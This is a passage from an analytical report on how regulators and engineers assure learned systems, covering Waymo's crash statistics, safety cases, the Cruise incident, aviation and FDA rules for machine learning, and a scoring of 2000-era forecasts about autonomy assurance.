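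That is the minimum, and every death during the test raises it. The table extends the calculation with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

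A small improvement over human drivers takes much longer to detect. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, its developer needs about 11 billion miles of driving for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is lower. The same 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive that far.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this result, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for relying on a bell-shaped distribution that is inaccurate when deaths are few. The criticism matters most for very safe fleets. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles. That is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. For a fleet with 20% fewer deaths, the test would include about 100 deaths, and the approximation works well.

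Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show before release, by test-driving alone, that their cars would kill fewer people. They expected some uncertainty to remain whatever other methods developers used. They suggested pilot services and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in, which is roughly what happened.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo, which began as a Google project, is the first company to approach the 275-million-mile mark and publish the details. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities up to June 2026. They could cover that distance only because Waymo was already running a taxi service.

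The minimum mileage rises as human drivers' death rate falls. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. At that rate, the minimum is 272 million miles. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the minimum to 303 million miles.

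But the minimum no longer applies to Waymo, because at least two people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and landed in the path of another car. Both deaths count even if Waymo's software was not to blame, because the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

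Two deaths in 271 million miles are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 0.09 and 2.7 per 100 million miles. The death rate for Waymo's cars could therefore be a tenth of the national average or twice as high. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Waymo, because when two human drivers collide and one person dies, the national rate spreads that death over the miles of both vehicles, whereas a count of Waymo's crashes assigns the whole death to Waymo. Waymo reports no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. At its early 2026 pace of about 17 million miles a month, it would reach 578 million miles around the end of 2027, if nobody else died.

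Injuries are common enough to allow much firmer conclusions. The expected numbers below are for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Some of the counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
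| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even for serious injuries, where Waymo had only three crashes, the upper 95% limit is about eight, far below 58. A biased comparison is the greater risk. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury figures to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo also matched the human figures to the districts where its cars drive, but could not match them by time of day. The count of serious injuries leaves out crashes for which Waymo could not obtain a police report.

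An outside study found a smaller but still large benefit. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an insurer-funded research institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After the researchers excluded trivial incidents that a human driver would not have reported, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

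IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Without mileage, nobody outside a company can tell whether its cars are safe.

The results also combine many versions of the software. Under the British nuclear rule that Littlewood and Strigini described, each new version would start again from zero miles. Waymo pools the versions because dividing the data would leave too little for each. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but the record of older versions can't rule out a serious new fault in the latest one.

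### Safety cases for driverless cars

Since developers can't drive far enough before release, they have turned to safety cases. UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation UL published in 2020, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover, from sensor faults to maintenance, and requires an independent assessment. It does not set a pass mark for driving performance. Developers follow it voluntarily in the United States.

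Older car standards dealt mainly with faults, such as the electrical and electronic faults covered by ISO 26262 (2011). A learned system can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. For example, the camera may send a clear image of someone lying in the road, but the network does not recognise a person. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards. Developers following it look for situations the system handles badly, including ones they had not thought of, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

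The main claim in Waymo's safety case is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company breaks this down into claims about the cars' equipment, how they drive and how the company runs the service. It sets criteria for each and checks every new release against them. Crash data from the road then show whether the process worked.

A safety case can use a much shorter driving record than Kalra and Paddock's figures suggest, as a researcher points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Kalra and Paddock treated the car as if only its mileage were known. In practice, developers have other evidence before the driving starts, so it is more realistic to ask how much confidence the driving adds.

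Suppose the safety case makes an assessor 90% sure that a car has one death per billion miles, and the only other possibility is that it has two per 100 million, about twice the rate of a human driver. The safer car has a 90% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, compared with 14% for the more dangerous one. If the car drives that far without a death, the assessor's confidence should rise from 90% to about 98%. An assessor who began at 50% would reach only 87%. The conclusion therefore depends on how good the safety case was as well as on the miles driven, and there is no agreed way to turn a safety case into a percentage. Littlewood and Strigini had pointed out the same gap for proofs in 2000.

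### The Cruise accident

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and responded as it normally would, by pulling over. The car dragged her about 20 feet (Understanding AI, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, 2026).

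Pulling over was the Cruise car's fallback, the action meant to make it safe after something went wrong. InnoCube could safely drift when its monitor switched the network off, but a car has no action that is safe in every situation. In November 2025 a Waymo in Arizona made the opposite mistake when a teenager got out while it was moving. The car stopped with a wheel on his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. A fixed rule to always move or always stay still after a collision could not have prevented both mistakes. The car has to work out what has happened, which is the kind of perception task that engineers use neural networks for in the first place.

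Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was present and someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo seemed partly responsible, its car had usually stopped in a bad place. In one case, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Another driver steered around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

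California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. It judged the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because Cruise's first account had left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with the federal government. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A safety case depends on evidence from the developer, so a regulator who can't trust the developer can't rely on the case, however good its technical argument.

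### National and international rules for cars

Governments differ in how much evidence they want before allowing a driverless car into service. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. The states decide who may run a driverless service. Germany passed a law in 2021 that allows driverless vehicles in approved areas, and the European Union adopted rules in 2022 for approving them in limited numbers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver, whose record includes crashes caused by drink and tiredness, but it is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover.

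On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) notes that the adoption came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed. The rules took about ten years to write, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley.

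The forum adopted two documents because countries belong to different treaties. One, regulation number 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a technical regulation that countries with other systems, including the United States, can use as a basis for their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case, to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to continue monitoring after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' record of the forum's discussions in March shows that the drafters chose to rely more on these duties than on tests with fixed pass marks.

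Fixed tests would be easier to enforce, but a developer could train a system to pass them. A car that brakes correctly for a test dummy at 30 miles per hour might not brake for a person carrying a large mirror. With a safety case, an assessor can ask about the mirror, but the result depends on the assessor's skill. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology". New UN regulations normally take at least six months to come into force, so manufacturers could not yet get approval under regulation number 185 in early December 2026.

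Regulators can also withdraw acceptance for part of a service, as California did in November 2026. Three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, although the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo then paused freeway trips everywhere. It was the company's second halt on Californian freeways that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

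The ban is consistent with Waymo's crash statistics, which compare driving on ordinary city streets. The company had too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Its 271 million miles provide strong evidence about injuries on those streets but little evidence about freeway construction zones.

### Aviation's dates for machine learning

EASA, the European aviation regulator, published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. The agency expected the first approvals in 2025, for systems that assist pilots, and autonomous airliners from about 2035. It published guidance on systems that assist people in December 2021, and added guidance on systems that work with people as a team in March 2024. A revised roadmap in 2023 widened the plan from machine learning to other kinds of AI, including programs that reason from rules people have written.

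Approvals did not keep pace. As far as is publicly known, EASA had not certified a neural network for a safety-related function on board an aircraft by the end of 2025, and its general rules were still a proposal a year later. The roadmap's date for autonomous airliners is still in the future.

Manufacturers also need an agreed way to show that they have followed good practice, as DO-178C provides for ordinary software. In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee to write an equivalent for machine learning. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the committee's first product, examined where existing standards do not fit machine learning. The committee had planned to release this study within six months, according to *WG-114*, the web page of EUROCAE's group, but it took more than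 a year.

The standard itself, which has the double name ARP6983 and ED-324, has also slipped:

| Date | Status of the standard |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | SAE's first ballot ended with about 1,800 comments to answer |
| August 2025 | EUROCAE opened a 45-day consultation; the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 |
| October 2026 | Still a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 |

The committee missed its publication date by at least half a year, although it was planning only ten months ahead and its own work should have been easier to forecast than a scientific advance. Judging by the number of comments, one reason may be that a consensus standard has to satisfy manufacturers, suppliers and authorities on two continents.

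The committee has narrowed the problem. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting with the American regulator, the first edition of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Learning must end before the system enters service. The standard also can't be used where a failure could be worse than "major", the middle of aviation's five severity levels, so it excludes a learned controller on which an airliner's survival depends. Reinforcement learning, the method behind InnoCube's controller, is left for a later edition, and EUROCAE does not expect its preliminary study of that subject until June 2027.

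The committee presents the limit on severity as a precaution against the novelty of the technology. The limit also corresponds roughly to what testing can show. Aviation guidance generally allows a major failure no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/F rule, a developer needs 300,000 hours without such a failure, which 100 simulators running continuously could complete in about four months. For a "hazardous" failure, the next level of severity, the usual limit is one in 10 million hours, and the same simulators would need 34 years. Both estimates assume that the simulators resemble real flight closely enough, which is difficult to establish.

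Within these limits, the draft treats a trained model much like other software. Developers set requirements for the whole system, then derive requirements for the model's performance and its training data. They assess the model and the code that prepares its inputs together, as one defined unit. The draft calls for evidence about the data, the training process and the results, rather than a trace from each weight to a requirement. This evidence must be more rigorous where a failure would do more harm.

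Aviation regulators have been slower than road regulators to accept learning systems, partly because flying is already much safer than driving. Driverless cars replace human drivers, who kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so even an imperfect system can save lives. Airliners use conventional software that very rarely causes a fatal accident. A neural network that only matched it would add risk for the regulator and bring little safety benefit to passengers.

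### Diagnosis without a doctor

Medical regulators could accept more familiar evidence. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

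The company tested the device at ten primary care sites with 900 patients. Experts at an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Results were available for 819 patients, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. The device correctly identified 173 of them, or 87%, and cleared 556 of the 621 others, or 90%. Before the trial, the company had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5%.

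With 198 patients who had the disease, the 87% figure is accurate to within about five percentage points. A few hundred patients were enough because each one provided a test of the device, and experts could establish the correct diagnosis. Measuring a car's fatality rate takes far more testing, because a car may travel 100 million miles before it has a fatal crash.

The acceptable failure rate was also far higher. IDx-DR missed about one in eight of the patients it was supposed to find, which would be intolerable in a flight controller. But retinopathy usually develops slowly, so the next annual test may catch a missed case. The FDA also noted that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. For them, the alternative to the device was often no examination. The authorisation excluded some groups, including people already diagnosed with retinopathy, because the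 trial did not support using the device on them.

The trial measured diagnostic accuracy. It did not show that fewer people went blind, since that would also depend on whether patients kept their appointments with the specialist. Regulators routinely accept evidence of accuracy alone for diagnostic tests.

### Frozen models and planned changes

IDx-DR's developers fixed its model before the trial, so it did not learn from the patients it examined, and every clinic used the version the FDA had assessed. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency noted that the machine-learning devices it had authorised so far were typically "locked" in this way. If a company made a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it usually had to apply again.

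Freezing a model keeps the evidence valid for longer, but it also preserves the model's faults. If a hospital buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different, accuracy may fall even though the software hasn't changed. The company might be able to correct this by retraining the model, but filing a new application for each correction takes time and money.

The FDA responded by approving some changes in advance. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for later modifications. Congress gave such plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. A plan must describe the intended changes, set out how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

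For example, the maker of a program that detects pneumonia on X-rays might plan to retrain it twice a year with images from new scanners. It would release a new version only if the program still found at least 90% of cases in a sealed set of test images and did not become noticeably worse for any age group. The FDA would assess this procedure once, and the company could then release each version that met these criteria without a new application. Extending the program to detect lung cancer would fall outside the plan, so the company would have to apply again.

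A plan should limit how often developers can use the same test images, or require new ones, because a retrained version can pass by luck. If a company tries 20 versions that are no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of looking better, the chance that at least one will pass is 64%.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach. If a provider describes changes to a high-risk system at its first assessment, making them later does not count as a substantial modification that would require another assessment. This applies even to systems that continue to learn. In both cases the regulator accepts a procedure for producing future models without seeing the models.

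### Learning in service

At Asilomar in 2000, specialists agreed that on-line learning was much harder to assure than off-line learning. Regulators' decisions since then mostly support that view. Waymo collects data, trains new software centrally and tests it before release, rather than letting each car learn from its own journeys. The aviation committee excluded on-line learning. Companies with an FDA change plan generally retrain and test a model before putting it into service, so each update is a new case of off-line learning.

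The FDA's guidance also allows a plan to include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ from one hospital to another. But no regulator is publicly known to have authorised a diagnostic neural network that continuously retrains itself on the patients it examines. Such a network would also be hard to retrain in practice, because it needs correct diagnoses to learn from its mistakes, and a clinic that uses the device to avoid specialist examinations won't usually have them.

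Regulators have accepted a narrower form of learning in service. In May 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet, an automatic insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The user enters only their body weight, and the pump then keeps adjusting its doses based on how their glucose responds. Its method is closer to conventional adaptive control than to a neural network, but specialists in 2000 would have called it an adaptive system.

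Several things make the iLet easier to assure than a learning flight controller. It adjusts a few quantities within fixed rules, so its designers can limit how far it departs from safe doses. It gets frequent feedback from a glucose sensor, and an alarm alerts the user if glucose falls too low. An ordinary clinical trial could also test the learning itself on many different people, because each participant's pump started with almost no information and learned during the 13 weeks. A standard long-term measure of average blood glucose fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the main pump group and stayed at 7.7% in the standard-care group.

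A trial of this kind would be much harder for a controller that relearns after an aircraft is damaged. Engineers can't damage hundreds of airliners in different ways and count how many land safely, and simulation would cover only the damage they had thought of. The iLet also has hours or days to correct a poor setting, whereas the F-15's network had to help within seconds.

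## The forecasts scored, and why they were met or missed

By December 2026, almost every date that forecasters had set around 2000 had passed. The table below shows grades for 17 forecasts from 2000 to 2010 and labels those that were really goals. It also shows the furthest stage of adoption known by December 2026, even if that stage came too late to affect the grade.

| Source and date | Predicted event | Outcome | Furthest stage | Grade |
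|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group at the HDCC workshop, 2001 | Assuring autonomous and adaptive systems will take at least 20 years | No general solution by January 2021 | Accepted, for a few narrow uses | Met |
| Hoare, 2005 (goal) | A verifying compiler and five other signs of success by about 2020 | One sign met, two partly met, two missed, one open to interpretation | Demonstrated | Partly met |
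| Hoare and colleagues, 2007 (goal) | A theory, a toolset and realistic verified programs by April 2022 | Programs in use, theory incomplete, no single toolset | Demonstrated | Partly met |
| Pentagon, 2001 | Drones revise their tactics as a group by 2007 | Two test aircraft came close in 2005 | Demonstrated | Partly met |
| Pentagon, 2001 | Two higher levels of autonomy by 2008 and 2013 | No known demonstration by either date | None known | Missed |
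| Pentagon, 2002 | Combat drones the size of an F-16 in operation by 2012 | One design in testing | Demonstrated | Missed |
| Pentagon, 2005 | Unmanned aircraft replace the F-15 and F-16 by 2025 | First prototypes of unmanned wingmen flew in 2025 | Demonstrated | Missed |
| U.S. Congress, 2000 (goal) | One-third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015 | No such aircraft known, and far too few vehicles | Demonstrated | Missed |
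| Army task force, by 2002 | Follower vehicles by 2009, networked autonomous vehicles by 2025 | Neither in service | Demonstrated, for follower trucks | Missed |
| NASA, 2002 | A network that corrects errors directly learns in flight on the F-15 in early 2004 | First did so in 2006 | Demonstrated | Missed |
| NASA's project manager, early 2000s | A production-like version flies on a transport aircraft in about 2005 | Work still confined to the F-15 in 2006 | Demonstrated, on the F-15 only | Missed |
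| Lutz, 2000 | Significant progress on five software safety problems within a decade | Partial progress by 2007 | Varies | Not scorable: no threshold |
| Pecheur, around 2000 | Software developers adopt model checking once it is easy to use | Specialists use it on critical code | Demonstrated | Not scorable: no date |
| Pecheur and Lowry, 2000 to 2002 | Close control of spacecraft from Earth becomes impractical | Mars rovers do much of their own driving, but people still direct them | Routine, for driving | Not scorable: no date or threshold |
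| Lowry, 2002 | Large spacecraft programs suffer critical errors unless methods improve | Methods improved | Not applicable | Not scorable: condition failed |
| National Research Council, 2002 | Technology for three kinds of autonomous ground vehicle ready by 2009, 2015 and 2025 if research fills every gap | Gaps remained | Demonstrated, for follower trucks | Not scorable: condition failed |
| Dahm, 2010 | Guaranteeing adaptive systems may take most of a decade, "if not more" | No certified adaptive controller in commercial airspace by 2018 | Demonstrated, on aircraft | Not scorable: no latest date |

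Only one forecast came fully true, and it predicted a lack of progress. Ten others gave a date for some advance, and none of them was fully right. Stricter scoring would add the National Research Council's vehicle forecasts to the misses, although their dates were conditional.

### Three readings of the 20-year estimate

People have taken the best-known estimate in at least three ways, and each deserves a different grade.

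The working group's forecast was met if it is read as "not solved before about 2020". This depends on what "solved" means, which the group did not define. If proving something about some learned system were enough, the forecast would have failed in about 2010, when Pulina and Tacchella did so for small networks. But the group was discussing a whole class of systems, and in January 2021 nobody had a general way to show that they were safe.

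If the forecast is read as "solved by about 2020", it was missed. A generous grader might call it "partly met" because the FDA had accepted a neural network that screens for eye disease in 2018, but the trial behind that decision did not provide a method that anyone could use for a flight controller. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, uses a looser timing rule, which counts a forecast as successful if the event happens within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the date. Under that rule, a 20-year forecast made in January 2001 could be met at any time from January 2015 to January 2027.

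The third reading treats the estimate as a lower bound, which a late success cannot refute. This reading fits the words "at least" best, but such a forecast deserves only modest credit. Suppose three specialists in 2001 thought that the chance of someone solving the problem in any given year was 10%, 3% and 1%. The first would have put the chance that it was still open after 20 years at 12%, the second at 54% and the third at 82%. The outcome is good evidence against the first specialist's view, since it was 4.5 times as likely on the second's. It gives little reason to favor the third specialist's view over the second's, although the second expected to wait about 33 years on average and the third 100. Both could honestly have said "at least 20 years". The estimate also deserves no further credit for years after 2021, since it did not cover them.

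### What experts thought near the deadline

Specialists kept publishing lists of open problems as the deadline approached. The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group (2014) first met in April 2014, at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Its central question was how much evidence is enough. The group observed that regulators have thresholds for passing a system, but that nobody fully understands why the existing procedures work. This makes it hard to design equivalent procedures for systems that the existing ones do not fit.

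Four years later, the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the field for a meeting between American and British officials. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) listed ten challenges. They found that formal methods still worked only on fairly small systems, could not express every desired property, and might have to be redone after any change to the system. They also thought ordinary statistical testing could not show that catastrophic failures were rare enough in systems with so many possible states.

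The table compares their list with the problems that specialists raised at Asilomar in 2000 and with the grand challenges that Leahy and colleagues published in 2024.

| Problem | Asilomar, 2000 | Institute for Defense Analyses, 2018 | Grand challenges, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | Hard for any adaptive system, and poorly understood for on-line learning | Often incomplete because they rely on comparison with people | No agreed way to specify ethical, legal and social expectations |
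| Connecting the parts to the whole | Hard to divide a system-wide property among components | Hard to tell which behaviour makes a mission succeed or fail | Perception, decisions and actions need different kinds of specification |
| Leaving familiar conditions | Learned systems often can't tell when this happens | Monitors must watch decisions as well as physical limits | A monitor may detect trouble without knowing the right response |
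| Changing in service | Perhaps unsolvable as stated | Testers must predict what the system may become | The system may have to reassess its own verification |
| Training and test data | Hard to find gaps | The data themselves need verification and validation | Left to specialists in machine learning |
| Deliberate attack | Not listed | New weaknesses that a human operator would not have | Not listed |

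The first four problems appear in every list, but the lists don't show how much progress research had made, because they leave out solved problems. At Asilomar, for example, Pecheur and colleagues recorded a request for NASA to supply realistic examples for verification researchers to try their tools on, and a need for measures to compare those tools. The collision-avoidance networks and the annual verification competition later provided both for neural networks.

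A dependability workshop opened on 29 January 2021, within three weeks of the end of the 20 years. IFIP (2021), an international federation of computing societies, asked participants to debate the hypothesis that Level 3 cars "cannot be made acceptably safe with current technology and practices." A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person has to take over when prompted. The programme does not record a verdict, but specialists would have had no reason to debate the question if they had generally agreed that the problem was solved.

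Two of the speakers had worked on assurance for decades. Strigini, who had calculated the limits of statistical testing with Littlewood in 2000, spoke about the gap between the safety a car needs and what testing can show before it enters service. Rushby argued that conventional monitors can usually guard a car's actions if its picture of the surroundings is right. He thought most of the remaining work was in assuring that picture.

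Leahy and colleagues ordered their challenges by how soon they expected usable solutions, but gave no dates because progress would differ so much between industries. Others looked more than 20 years ahead. Boeing and NASA's *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop* (2022), for example, sought contributions to a roadmap called "Vision 2045".

### How long the methods took

The next table shows how long three methods took to reach each stage of adoption, with the years since each method was proposed in brackets.

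| Method | Proposal | Shown in research | Demonstrated on a real system | Accepted by an authority | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time monitors | 1999 | By 2006 (at most 7) | 2006 (7) | 2014 (15) | 2014, on F-16 fighters (15) |
| Formal verification of neural networks | 2000 | About 2010 (10) | None known (more than 25) | None known | No |
| Fully verified system software | About 1970 | 2009 (39) | By 2022 (at most 52) | None known for a full proof | No (about 56) |

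The starting dates are uncertain. For monitors, the table uses the date of the earliest paper on run-time assurance that Haugh and colleagues cite, but the idea is probably older. For neural networks, it starts from the discussion at Asilomar, and for system software, from Jim King's original idea of a verifying compiler. Starting instead from Hoare's revival of that idea in 2003 would shorten the interval from 39 years to six.

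Monitors spread fastest, partly because they involve a narrower claim. The system on the F-16 only has to check that the aircraft can still avoid the ground, not that the pilot's decisions are good. In August 2018, when a Pentagon roadmap recommended monitors for the most demanding adaptive systems, F-16 pilots had already been flying with one for almost four years. Narrower claims were also proved sooner for ordinary software. Airbus could prove the absence of run-time errors in the A340's main flight control program in 2003, six years before anyone completed the much stronger proof for seL4.

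Network verification has progressed rapidly but has no known use as evidence for a system in service. The ACAS Xu networks that researchers verified were prototypes. In 2001, Pentagon planners assumed that a technology usually enters service 15 years after its laboratory demonstration, which would have meant about 2025 for network verification. One likely reason for the delay is that authorities have approved learned systems on other evidence, such as clinical trials and driving records. A developer has little reason to pay for a proof that no regulator asks for, particularly if it covers only tiny changes to an image.

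### Testing the explanations

Neural networks have grown enormously since 2000, which explains why a proof about a language model still seems remote, but this growth does not seem to be the main reason for the delay. Verifiers can now handle networks the size of the small controllers that specialists had in mind around 2000 in seconds, yet aviation authorities are not publicly known to have certified one for a safety-related function on board an aircraft. Growth also can't explain the forecast dates that were missed before deep networks became common in the 2010s, including most of the military ones.

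Missing specifications explain more of the technical record. Researchers succeeded where somebody could write down the right behaviour, as with the seL4 kernel, cryptographic code and advice on avoiding collisions. They made much less progress on recognising pedestrians. A clear specification was not enough for the F-15's controller, which had to make the aircraft move like an ideal one. Its flight tests gave mixed results because the learning did not work reliably. Regulators can sometimes approve a system without a written specification. Nobody defined diabetic retinopathy in terms of pixels, but experts could examine each patient and judge whether the device's diagnosis was right.

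That example also shows statistical evidence being used where specialists in 2000 had expected proof. The participants at Asilomar had found statistical testing unsatisfying, but regulators accepted it for a medical device whose errors were frequent enough to count. Waymo has since used statistical evidence to show a large reduction in injuries. Some learned systems therefore entered service without a solution to the original problem. Aviation lagged because catastrophic failures there are too rare to count in testing.

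Military programmes missed their timetables mainly because of changes in funding and institutions, especially the Pentagon's cancellation of its joint combat-drone programme and Future Combat Systems. But cancellation wasn't the only reason, since the Army kept working on follower trucks after 2009 and still had only prototypes about 15 years later. Nor was money the reason NASA's flight tests ended without a certified controller, since the team flew its network.

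Specialists were generally better at predicting what would be hard than when the technology would be ready. They were right that on-line learning would be harder to assure than off-line learning, that requirements would be a problem and that perception would hold back ground vehicles. They also considered formal analysis of trained networks intractable or unrealistic, but it proved feasible for small networks. Judgements of difficulty are easier to get right, because most have no date or threshold that could prove them wrong.

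Research on other forecasts supports the distinction. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while forecasts based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. The trends the Pentagon's planners used were mainly in hardware. They had no comparable data over time on how much autonomy an authority would accept, and trends in processor speed did not provide it.

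### How other long-range forecasts turned out

Studies of long-range forecasting give very different success rates. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Fye and colleagues found that 38% to 39% of technology forecasts succeeded over periods of up to ten years, but only 14% over longer periods. Kott and Perconti examined 81 military forecasts from the 1990s about 2020 and found an average score of 0.76 out of 1.

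These figures are not directly comparable because the two teams defined success differently. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a tested prototype. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen near the predicted year, with an error of no more than 30% of the forecast period. If a novelist in 1991 imagined a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count a success, but Fye and colleagues would count a failure because it came 15 years early.

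Kott and Perconti's rule is also a poor guide to assurance, because they deliberately excluded whether anyone trusted the technology enough to use it. One forecast in their study was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Seven of the nine experts who assessed it gave it full marks, although the Army had no autonomous combat vehicle in service. All ten experts on the panel were civilian Army employees, and they made their assessments before 2020. Kott and Perconti removed vague forecasts and qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made", and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

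Their results do differ greatly by field, with forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaging 0.87 and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaging 0.65. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) found a similar gap in 100 forecasts from 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. Forecasts about assuring computers have done much worse than forecasts about computers, probably because assurance depends on requirements and institutions as well as processing power.

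Some of the samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Kott and Perconti cite a study of 18 predictions about mental health care, of which 13 (72%) proved right after 30 years. Someone tossing a coin for each prediction would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The samples behind Fye and colleagues' work are larger. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives 310 verified forecasts for the first study and 1,055 for an extension in 2012. But the extension started with 2,092 forecasts precise enough to assess, so the researchers verified only about half.

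Mullins studied 423 forecasts of ten years or more and found that they did better than uninformed guesses, with no clear decline in accuracy over longer periods. This seems at odds with the 14% figure. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it. The study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which gave odd results for other kinds of claim. He also found its model of an uninformed guess unconvincing, and without a good baseline, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

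Experts who stated probabilities in advance provide better evidence. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined judgements from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives scores of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on the 25-year nuclear questions. A score of 1 means the forecasters always gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Experts can therefore sometimes rank distant possibilities well, but these questions concerned things that rarely change, and the scores don't measure whether the experts could have named the year.

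Mullins found that forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and so did Fye and colleagues. But none of the ten dated forecasts of progress in autonomy and assurance fully came true on time. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability that all ten would miss is about 1 in 1,000. The ten are not independent, however, and they come from only five sources: the Pentagon, Congress, the Army, NASA, and Hoare and his colleagues. Treating each source as a single forecast raises the probability to 1 in 32. That still suggests a bias towards optimism, although several of the ten were goals, whose dates people often set early on purpose.

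### Which forecasts survive

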